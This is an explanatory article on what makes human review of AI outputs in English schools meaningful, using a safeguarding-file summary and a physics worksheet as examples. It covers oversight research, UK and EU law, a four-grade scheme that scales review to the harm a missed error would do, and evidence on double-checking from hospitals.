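# Human review of AI outputs: the time, expertise and authority that make it meaningful

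## What human review must achieve before it counts

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone uses or acts on it. UK and EU data protection law attaches consequences to whether such a check took place, the EU's AI Act requires a form of it for high-risk systems, and many schools and employers include it in their own policies. All of these rules assume that the reviewer will notice when an output is wrong and be able to do something about it. The evidence for this is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and others in which people accepted bad outputs or overrode good ones.

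Suppose two documents in an English secondary school are both marked as checked by a member of staff. One is a worksheet on percentages, with an answer key, that a teacher made with a chatbot. The other is a one-page summary of a pupil's safeguarding file (the UK term for protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse, neglect and other harm is "safeguarding"). An AI agent wrote the summary after searching six years of records, staff emails and attendance notes. The designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection, will take it into a meeting this afternoon.

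A reviewer's sign-off can mean a good deal for the worksheet but may mean almost nothing for the summary. Nearly everything that could be wrong with the worksheet is on the page, so a maths teacher who works the questions will find the bad ones, and an error that slips through causes ten minutes of confusion in class. But suppose the agent left out of the summary a note from three years ago in which the child told a teaching assistant that she was frightened to go home. The summary would read just as smoothly without it, and a colleague could check every sentence, find them all true, and sign. Only someone who opened the records would learn that the note existed.

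An AI output is anything an AI system produces that people may use or act on, including the predictions, content, recommendations and decisions listed in the AI Act. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching records and writing them up, without a person approving each step. The reviewer is whoever checks the output, and an override is when the reviewer changes, rejects or stops it. Oversight is nominal when a person has a formal role in the process but cannot, or does not, change its results. It is effective when that person's involvement measurably reduces the errors or harm that get through.

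Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also judge oversight by its results. Their preprint, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a colleague who happens to glance at an output does not count; someone must be given the job and trained for it. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

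### The click and the correction

The obvious way to build review into software is an approval button. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) work out what such a button secures by asking what would happen without the person. If nothing comes out until somebody clicks, the person is a gate, necessary to produce the result. If the system delivers its result anyway but a person can block or change it, the person is a switch. The lead is a gate if the school's system sends the summary to the meeting only after she approves it, and a switch if the system sends it at four o'clock unless she stops it.

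A reviewer is a gate if the process cannot continue without their approval, whatever they know about the output. A lead who sees only the finished page and an "approve" button, thirty times a week, is as necessary to the process as one who reads the file each time. Baum and Laux accordingly treat a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but they deny that approving everything without judging it makes someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system.

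A reviewer can also have the power to correct a system without a button for it. A deputy head who reads a sample of last month's summaries and has the agent's search settings changed is correcting the system, but too late for any summary the school has already used. She could correct those summaries in time if the school held each batch until she had read it. Baum and Laux put less weight on the elapsed time than on whether the person can step in before the output takes effect.

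Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the strict sense always sits outside the chain that produces the decision. That fits a control room better than a school office, where the person approving the output is usually the only one who could catch an error. They accept that one person may both take part in the process and oversee it, but say that someone who must act for the process to finish becomes part of it and has a stake in finishing it. They suggest having a second, independent person look at patterns across many outputs, and designing the system to show the reviewer where an independent benchmark disagrees with their judgement. They use "human in the loop" only for a person who must act before the process can finish. Policies mostly use it for any check a person makes before an output goes into use, and "human-in-the-loop review" normally has that wider meaning.

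### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably, and so be an effective overseer, if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
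- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk, to know what they could do about it and to foresee what each action would lead to. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available courses and then carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests no more than their proper weight.

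On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so the paper defines effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a school never gave the safeguarding lead access to the records, it cannot fairly hold her responsible for what the summary left out. There is some evidence that people in this position also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The study measured how people felt, so it cannot show how many crashes a real choice would have prevented.

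In practical terms the four conditions come down to five things that an organisation can give or withhold.

| What the reviewer needs | Condition it serves | Worksheet | Summary of a safeguarding file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Can correct or bin the sheet without asking | Can reject the summary and delay whatever depends on it |
| Access to the source | Epistemic access | The sheet itself and the curriculum it should match | All the records in the agent's reach, including those it did not use |
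| Expertise | Epistemic access | Subject knowledge at that level | Child protection training and a grasp of how the agent searches |
| Time | Epistemic access and, at the extreme, causal power | Enough to work every question | Enough to read records as well as the summary |
| No reason to wave it through | Fitting intentions | Seldom a problem | No deadline, target or awkward paperwork that makes approval the easy choice |

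Time is in the table because a reviewer in a hurry may have every record open and still not know what is in them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is under fifteen seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were about what overseers want from an interface, so they do not show how many wrong marks participants missed.

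The system, as well as the boss, can give reviewers reasons to approve outputs too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it grows when a system is usually right, because it then makes sense to direct attention elsewhere. After a long run without trouble, it can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Holding reviewers accountable does not reliably fix this. Reviewers who must explain their decisions may look harder, but if only overrides require a written report, they have a reason not to override.

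Gaube and colleagues cover much the same ground with questions that someone inspecting an existing review could ask. Do the reviewers have the right information? Can they pick out the part that matters? Do they interpret it correctly? Can they act, and is the action feasible at that moment? Reviewers can notice the right information and still misinterpret it. For example, a reviewer may see a line in the file about a new adult collecting the child from school and not recognise it as a warning sign, and more access to records would not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found two formally designated overseers, each of whom might leave the problem to the other.

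None of this has been proven experimentally. Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and say that the links between particular working conditions and the four requirements still need considerable empirical research. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four domains as a documentation exercise and did not measure whether harm fell. The conditions are useful for identifying ways a review can fail, but a reviewer who meets all of them on paper might still miss something important, such as a note about a frightened child.

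### The legal tests

In the UK, the central provision is Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's version of the General Data Protection Regulation. Parliament added it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and most of that Act's data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. The rules on automated decisions apply to significant decisions about a person that are solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

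The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO; since 30 September 2026 the Information Commission), explained in draft guidance of 31 March 2026 what makes involvement meaningful. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person should meet five criteria:

1. They assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome.
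2. They are able to influence that outcome.
3. They have the discretion and the authority to alter the decision.
4. They have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not regard the list as exhaustive. It expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so it rejects ad hoc spot checks as a substitute. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. In one of the ICO's examples, human involvement is meaningful when an HR manager looks at clocking-in data that a system has flagged and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. There is no meaningful involvement when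 an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and nobody reviews the result.

This guidance was probably still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation page gives 29 May as the closing date, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest. Anyone relying on the five criteria should look for a final text first.

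These rules do not cover the worksheet, because it is not a decision about anybody. The summary might count as one. The ICO treats any conclusion reached after analysis as a decision if it may influence action or engage a person's rights, and it warns that a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for a child. If the lead reads the records and then decides whether to refer the family to social services, the decision is hers. If she adopts the agent's "no current concerns" without reading the records, the agent has in effect made the decision. Safeguarding files also often contain health information, which is special category data. An organisation may base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law supports the decision and a substantial public interest condition also applies. Whether the school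 acted lawfully can therefore depend on whether the lead's review was meaningful.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally prohibits subjecting people to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making*. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Baum and Laux object that, because of the word "solely", a decision seems to escape the prohibition if a human was merely present, even if that person only rubber-stamped it. Commentators tend to read the article more strictly. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) describes it as a restriction on decisions without meaningful human involvement, and links it to an €825 million fine on Uber. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing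 a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so an output can count as a decision earlier in the process than its makers expect. That ruling does not bind UK courts, but an agent that rates a child's level of risk is doing something similar to credit scoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of systems and applies only to those that the Act classes as high-risk, so neither of the school's documents comes under it merely because AI was involved. Providers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

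- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26(2) adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

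Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well and motive hardly at all. Sterz and colleagues also found that Article 14(4) covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This gap bears directly on the safeguarding file, because a reviewer could meet the wording about interpreting the summary without looking at what went into it.

California's definition deals with this more directly. The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, finalised in September 2025, set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. "Any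 other information" arguably reaches further than the ICO's fifth criterion, which concerns the data and factors behind the decision. The problem with the missing note about the frightened child was that it was not among them.

The UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in its report of 14 September 2026 that the presence of a human in the loop "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement ...". It argued that the person must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's result. Crick (2026), a UK government scientific adviser, adds in a personal post, *Human rights in the loop*, that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He discusses the report alongside Ben Green's 2022 critique of 41 oversight policies, many of which assumed abilities that people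 do not reliably have. The committee's recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### No minutes and no catch rate

None of these tests specifies a review time or a catch rate, the share of serious errors that a reviewer has to find. The ICO's five criteria require a trained person with real influence but don't indicate how long that person should spend. Two schools, one allowing two minutes for each summary and the other forty, could both record that a suitably qualified member of staff had reviewed the summaries. A review that misses half of the important omissions might still formally pass if the reviewer had the training, the records and the authority.

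Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Sterz and colleagues defend it by arguing that a level of knowledge or control that is ample in one setting may be far too little in another, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Baum and Laux say there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A court can judge after the event that review fell short in one case, but a head teacher has to decide beforehand how many minutes to allow for review and what miss rate is acceptable. Which figures are defensible depends on the consequences of a missed error.

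## Grade each kind of output by the harm a missed error would do

No school has enough staff to check everything its AI tools produce against the underlying records, and requiring staff to try could make review worse. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that people who must continuously approve an agent's work can develop alert fatigue and automation bias. So a school should decide what kind of check each kind of output gets before it sets review times or picks reviewers.

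1. List the kinds of output and name each by its use. "Replies to parents drafted with a chatbot" is a kind of output, and the name of the chatbot is not.
2. For each kind, describe the worst plausible error. Count omissions as errors, and leave out far-fetched disasters.
3. Answer the six questions below about that error.
4. Give the output the highest grade that any of the answers calls for. Averaging would let a small audience cancel out a serious harm, and a safeguarding summary may have only five readers.
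5. Write down who set the grade, who may challenge it and what would lead to a new one. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a preprint on AI assurance in public services, recommends a similar record for assessments of AI systems.

The people who would have to deal with the error should answer the questions. In a school, that means the safeguarding lead for child protection documents and the data protection officer for disclosures, not only whoever manages the software.

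### Six questions about the worst plausible error

- **How bad is it?** Assume that everyone believes the output and acts on it.
- **Can anyone undo the harm?** Undoing the action is not enough. The office can send a corrected email within a minute, but the wrong parent has already read the first one. In October 2026 the ICO reprimanded Staffordshire Police because the force had disclosed a domestic abuse victim's home address to the alleged abuser. No correction can take an address back.
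- **Who bears it?** People usually fix errors that cost them something themselves. A child may not even know that the document exists.
- **Is it about an identifiable person?** If so, data protection law applies, and an error that other readers would shrug off may matter a great deal to that person.
- **How many people does it reach?** One wrong date can send several hundred families to a locked school. A large audience can raise a grade, but a small one should never lower it.
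- **Will anyone downstream notice?** Pupils argue with a wrong answer key. Nobody at the afternoon meeting will miss a note that they have never seen.

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lists similar questions that the European Commission must weigh before it adds new uses to the high-risk list. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how far they depend on the outcome, whether age or status makes them vulnerable, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the result. Securiti's *Article 7*, a software vendor's summary, adds that outcomes affecting health or safety do not count as easily reversible. A school can borrow that rule and answer "no" to the question about undoing harm whenever a child's safety is involved.

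### Four grades and four kinds of review

The answers lead to one of four consequence grades. No regulator prescribes these four, and an organisation could reasonably use three or five.

| Grade | What a missed error would do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause a nuisance that someone would soon notice and put right | Sample: a person checks some of the outputs |
| 2 | Mislead many people or take real effort to correct, without harming anyone in particular | Read: a person reads every output before it goes out |
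| 3 | Misrepresent or harm an identifiable person in a way that a reader could not see on the page | Source check: a person compares every output with the records before anyone relies on it |
| 4 | Lead directly to action that affects someone's safety, rights or livelihood, with no later check likely to catch it | A person does the work and the AI assists |

Sampling at grade 1 means checking fewer outputs, but the checker should still review each sampled output properly. Reading at grade 2 catches visible errors, such as a bad tone or a wrong weekday, but it can't catch a fluent false statement. In the source check at grade 3, the reviewer has to check whether the records support everything in the output and whether the output includes everything important in the records.

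At grade 4 a person opens the records, forms the judgement and writes the document. The AI might find files, put dates in order or correct spelling. It might also list events that the draft omits, but only after the draft is finished, because someone who reads the AI's account first may have trouble forming an independent judgement.

The person setting the grade should ignore whether someone will review the output. Otherwise an output gets a low grade because it will be reviewed, and then a light review because its grade is low. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which were out for consultation until 23 June 2026, took a related but narrower position. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the draft, adding a person who cannot in practice overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

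A shortage of staff should not lower an output's grade either. If an output needs a source check and nobody has time to do one, the honest options are to find the time or stop producing the output.

### Six school outputs

| Output | Worst plausible error | What settles the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quiz | Wrong answers in the key | Pupils or the teacher would notice, and the harm is small | 1 |
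| Parent newsletter | Wrong date for a closure or trip | It reaches every family at once | 2 |
| Report comment | A false remark about a pupil's effort or behaviour | It is about a named pupil and stays on record | 3 |
| Reply to a parent's request for data | Another child's details left in, or relevant records left out | Nobody can undo a disclosure, and the parent can't see an omission | 3 |
| Safeguarding summary | A past disclosure by the child left out | The harm could be grave, and nobody reading the summary would notice | 3 if the reviewer opens the records, otherwise 4 |
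| Referral to social services | The danger to the child understated | Another agency may act on it, or decide not to | 4 |

Even at grade 3, a report comment can often be checked quickly, because the source is often a row in the mark book and a few lines in the behaviour log. A teacher who has taught the pupil all year can soon compare the comment with these. The grade determines what kind of check an output needs, but how long the check takes depends on the amount of source material.

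The same kind of document can move between grades. A newsletter item that names a pupil needs a source check even if the rest of the newsletter needs only a read-through. A quiz stops being a grade 1 output once its marks help decide which set a pupil joins.

The safeguarding summary is the hardest to place. Judged by harm alone, it belongs with the referral, but it can sit at grade 3 because records exist to check it against and the safeguarding lead still has to make her own decision afterwards. Neither reason holds if she has only the summary, so she should then read the file and write the summary herself, perhaps using the agent to help her find documents. A school has a good case for putting every such summary at grade 4, and the main drawback is the extra time.

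### The legal floor

An organisation can choose most of its grades, but UK data protection law limits its choice when an output is a significant decision about a person. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks for these decisions because some would never be checked.

This reasoning holds however accurate the system is. Suppose an AI system decides which of 400 pupils get extra tuition, and a teacher checks 40 of the decisions and finds no mistakes. The system alone still decided about the other 360 pupils, and a lower error rate would not change that.

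Sampling can still be lawful, but it means the school is making solely automated decisions, so it must provide the required safeguards and meet stricter conditions if it uses health or other special category data. A school that relies on human review to stay outside those rules has to review every decision. Reading each result is probably not enough, since one of the ICO's five criteria is that the reviewer takes into account the relevant data behind the decision. In practice, the minimum is therefore grade 3.

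More of a school's outputs may reach this floor than it expects. The ICO lists access to education and related opportunities among the effects that can make a decision significant, and gives awarding grades and personalised learning as examples. Where the same kind of decision matters a great deal to some people and little to others, the ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart. Few schools could predict which pupils a wrong decision about extra tuition would hurt most.

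Spot checks are still a useful addition. A deputy head who rechecks ten decisions a month may find that the reviewers have stopped checking the AI's outputs.

### How published schemes scale review

The ICO has also begun to set out what it expects of AI agents, and it opened a call for evidence on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it wants an agent's level of autonomy to be a deliberate design choice, backed by guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk of what the agent can do with personal data. The ICO mentions human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach, but the account doesn't list tiers.

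The ICO also expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful involvement. In the safeguarding example, the harmful step was the agent's choice of records, but the lead saw only the last step. A grade for "the summary" therefore has to cover the search as well as the writing.

These expectations are provisional. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (24 November 2026) that the call had closed and that guidance was due in spring 2027. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO accepted in an earlier report on agents that accuracy thresholds may need to vary by context, depending on the risk of harm.

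IMDA's framework lists factors that make an agent's failure more serious, including how much error the setting can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change data as well as read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Autonomy and task complexity make a failure more likely. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and counts sending communications as irreversible. Under that rule, a person would approve both the newsletter and the reply to the parent before they went out.

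IMDA is mainly concerned with what agents do, which suits a school less well. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, so it scores low for scope of action. Yet the agent that summarised the safeguarding file might have had read-only access and still caused harm through what it left out. IMDA's questions about sensitive data and tolerance of error would cover some of that risk. Its advice to keep approval requests short, without long logs or raw data, works for deciding whether to send an email, but a reviewer checking a summary against its source for omissions needs the raw data.

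In one of the framework's case studies, the enterprise software company Dayos scored each type of IT support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

- About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went to the agent alone. A reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks.
- For about 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and a qualified engineer must approve it.
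- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs but gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can run a graded scheme, but not that the grades are right. Access requests are in its lowest tier and permission modifications are in its highest, although an access request can easily lead to a permission modification. Password resets are also not fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, someone can change it again, but the impostor may already have read the account's emails.

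The AI Playbook (UK Government, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It tells departments and other public bodies to ensure that humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. That covers more than solely automated decisions, so it would include a safeguarding decision that the lead made herself after reading an AI summary. Where people need instant answers, as with chatbots, the Playbook moves human control to other stages, telling teams to test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly and give users a way to report problems that prompts a human review.

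The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate (*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025). A false match in those settings could deprive someone of their liberty, so the law does not set the level of review by harm alone.

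### Whether a second reviewer helps

Hospitals have tested the idea behind the two-person rule more than most organisations, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded each check as it happened. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' medical records to find errors.

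The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses almost always did some kind of check, but only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent one. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors among these 3,563 doses. The odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means fewer errors. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

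The result was better when nurses had a choice. They double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses where the hospital did not require it, and errors were less likely in those cases (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has already noticed something odd, and both nurses then look carefully. But this was an observational study, so the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway. The study also included only 36 independent checks where the policy applied, too few to show how well independent checking works. It is evidence against primed checks, the kind a busy office is likely to produce.

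The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 studies, three of which they rated as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously, which is fair because weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none.

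Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip double-checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the risk was low. They also cite earlier work suggesting that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it in higher-risk situations and provide the staff to do it.

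Targeting checks may lead to more errors, though. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 neonatal units in Italy. Those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked every drug. Units with no double-check did not differ significantly from units that checked everything. The errors were self-reported, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between units. Some units may have introduced targeted checks because they already had a problem, or may be more honest about mistakes. Grading outputs is also a way of targeting checks, so anyone who does it should occasionally look for errors in the lower grades.

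Checking a dose is much simpler than reading six years of records, so the size of these effects won't carry over to schools, but the reasons checks stop being independent probably will. If a school wants a second reviewer for a safeguarding summary, that person should start from the records and list what the summary ought to contain before seeing the summary or the first reviewer's opinion. A junior colleague should not be given a page the head teacher has already signed. A second review is most likely to be worth the time when the first reviewer is unsure. A second signature is no reason to lower the summary's grade.

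### How grading goes wrong

Organisations should grade each use of an AI tool, but many grade the tool itself. A school might keep a list of approved AI products and mark the meeting summariser "low risk". IMDA gives an agent that summarises internal meetings as its example of a setting where errors do little harm. That is true of a meeting about the car park, but the school may use the same software to summarise a meeting about whether a child is safe at home. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, handles this better by letting users set permissions for each project, with looser rules for an internal documentation site and stricter ones where the agent can reach sensitive data.

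Some systems can also undermine the grades because they send an output to a reviewer only when its confidence score is low. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that the scores in its own experiment were not validated measures of confidence in the final answer. The experiment was exploratory, with one task and one model, and did not test reviewers. But even an accurate confidence score does not measure harm. A summary that leaves out the most important note could still get a high score, so every output at grade 3 should go to a person whatever its score.

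A mistake is hardest to spot when a draft graded as low-risk later becomes a record. Suppose a form tutor uses AI to tidy up her notes after talking to a pupil. The notes are only a reminder for her, so nobody checks them. The AI changes "doesn't want to go to Dad's this weekend" to "is not going to Dad's this weekend". A month later she pastes the notes into the pupil's file. Two years on, an AI agent summarises the file, and a careful reviewer who checks the summary against the file misses the error because the two agree.

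Lawyers have raised a similar concern about asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two AI tools against the government's AI Playbook. One of its objections is that inaccurate information could enter the decision-making process without adequate procedural safeguards.

The remedy is to grade an output again whenever its use changes. A school can do this with a single rule that nothing drafted by AI goes into a pupil's file until someone has checked it against the original notes or with a person who was there. The tutor should check the draft while she still remembers the conversation, because once it is in the file, later reviewers will treat it as the source.

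## Check a lesson resource

A worksheet is much easier to review than a pupil's file, because its errors are mostly on the page and the teacher knows the subject and the class. If she misses one, a pupil may well point it out, and she can correct it at the start of the next lesson. But these advantages depend on who uses the worksheet, so a check that is enough for a physics teacher's own class may be too weak when a non-specialist teaches from the same sheet or pupils use it alone at home.

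### The order of the checks

1. Facts and answer key. Work every question, then compare the results with the key.
2. Curriculum and earlier lessons. Compare the sheet with the scheme of work and the textbook.
3. Reading level. Read it as the weakest reader in the class would.
4. Particular pupils. Look for a context or task that would upset or exclude someone.
5. Bias and copyright. Look at who appears in the examples, and at what material went into the prompt.

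The teacher should check the facts first, because a worksheet that teaches something false does more damage than a wordy one, and because a tidy layout makes this check the easiest to skip. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found AI-written plans coherent but weak on matching the curriculum and adapting work for different pupils. One of those studies also found factual errors and invented resources, so the teacher should open any website, book or video that the worksheet recommends.

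A worksheet can be accurate and still not fit the course. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher described a twelve-question test in which only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests but checked them against the book.

Length is a poor guide to reading level. *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that rewrites US maths problems around pupils' interests. The new problems averaged 50 words against 48 for the originals, but their Flesch-Kincaid score, which roughly corresponds to a US school grade, rose from 4.4 to 6.6. That suited these pupils, who were in grade 7 (Year 8 in England), though it might have been too hard for the weaker readers among them.

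Adapting a resource for particular pupils can introduce bias. In *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the Department for Education's training for school and college staff, the AI bias researcher Victoria Hedlund says that a request for a lesson on forces gives a fairly neutral result. If the teacher then asks for a version for autistic or dyslexic learners, the output includes assumptions about them, usually about what they can't do. For pupils with an education, health and care plan, the legal document that sets out a child's special support, she found that the output included social stories for girls and Lego therapy for boys. She gives no figures, but explains that the AI defaults to statistical norms when a prompt contains a label without further detail. A teacher would probably do better to ask for "shorter sentences and one instruction at a time" than for "a version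 for an autistic pupil".

Reviewers should repeat every check after any AI rewrite. In the maths study, the tool turned a problem about circles into a general proportion problem, and the teacher had to ask it to put the circles back.

### A worksheet on forces

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for twelve questions on forces and speed for a Year 8 class, with an answer key. Ten of the questions and their answers are fine.

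Question 5 reads: "A cyclist rides 3 km in 10 minutes. What is her average speed in metres per second?" The key gives 18 m/s, but 18 is her speed in kilometres per hour. The right answer is 5 m/s, because she covers 3,000 metres in 600 seconds.

Question 9 asks, "A player hits a puck and it slides across smooth ice. Which force keeps it moving forward?" The answer key gives "the force of the hit", but no force keeps the puck moving. The hit ends when the stick leaves the puck, which then keeps its speed until friction or another force slows it. Many pupils already believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it going, and this question would reinforce that mistake.

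A quick read would find a missing diagram, a repeated question, an American spelling or a sentence too long for some of the class, but it would probably miss both of these errors. Eighteen looks right for a cyclist because it is an ordinary cycling speed in kilometres per hour, and "the force of the hit" sounds like science. The teacher might correct a couple of spellings and feel that she had checked the sheet.

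If she works the questions herself, she will find the error in the cyclist's speed as soon as she does the division. She should write down her own answer before she looks at the key, because otherwise she may find a way to justify the key's answer of 18. Nurses in the hospital study were primed in much the same way in most of their double-checks.

The error in the puck question is harder to catch. A physics teacher who tries to answer question 9 will get stuck because it has no right answer, and will then notice that the key would teach something false. A biology teacher covering the topic might write "the hit", see that the key agrees and move on. Answering the questions only reveals an error if the reviewer's own answer is right, so it also helps to ask what a pupil who gets the mark for each question will believe. She could keep the puck and ask why it eventually stops instead.

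In the lesson, pupils would also be more likely to report one error than the other. A pupil who worked out 5 m/s will complain about the key, but probably nobody will complain about the puck error, because the pupils who hold the misconception will be marked correct.

### What the department asks, and what Oak's tool assumes

*Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, the Department for Education (DfE) policy paper for England, says in its October 2023 text that any AI-generated content requires professional judgement to check that it is accurate and appropriate. People and their organisations remain responsible for the final document, whatever tool they use. The department also warns that an AI tool may not have been trained on the English curriculum, and that people can sense-check a result only if they have a "schema", an organised body of knowledge, to compare it with.

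Because the policy covers any content, a school should not leave worksheets unread just because they are graded low consequence. It can reasonably have someone work through only a sample of the practice sheets in full, but the teacher should still read the rest.

The department's training materials, updated in May 2026, give more practical advice. Bukky Yusuf, a deputy headteacher, recommends deciding what the resource has to do, checking whether it does it, and then checking that it is accurate and suits the pupils. The presenter warns that many chatbots have a persuasive or overly agreeable tone that makes it difficult to be objective. The presenter also warns that staff who treat AI as if it understood things may become complacent about checking. Staff should be prepared to reject the first output.

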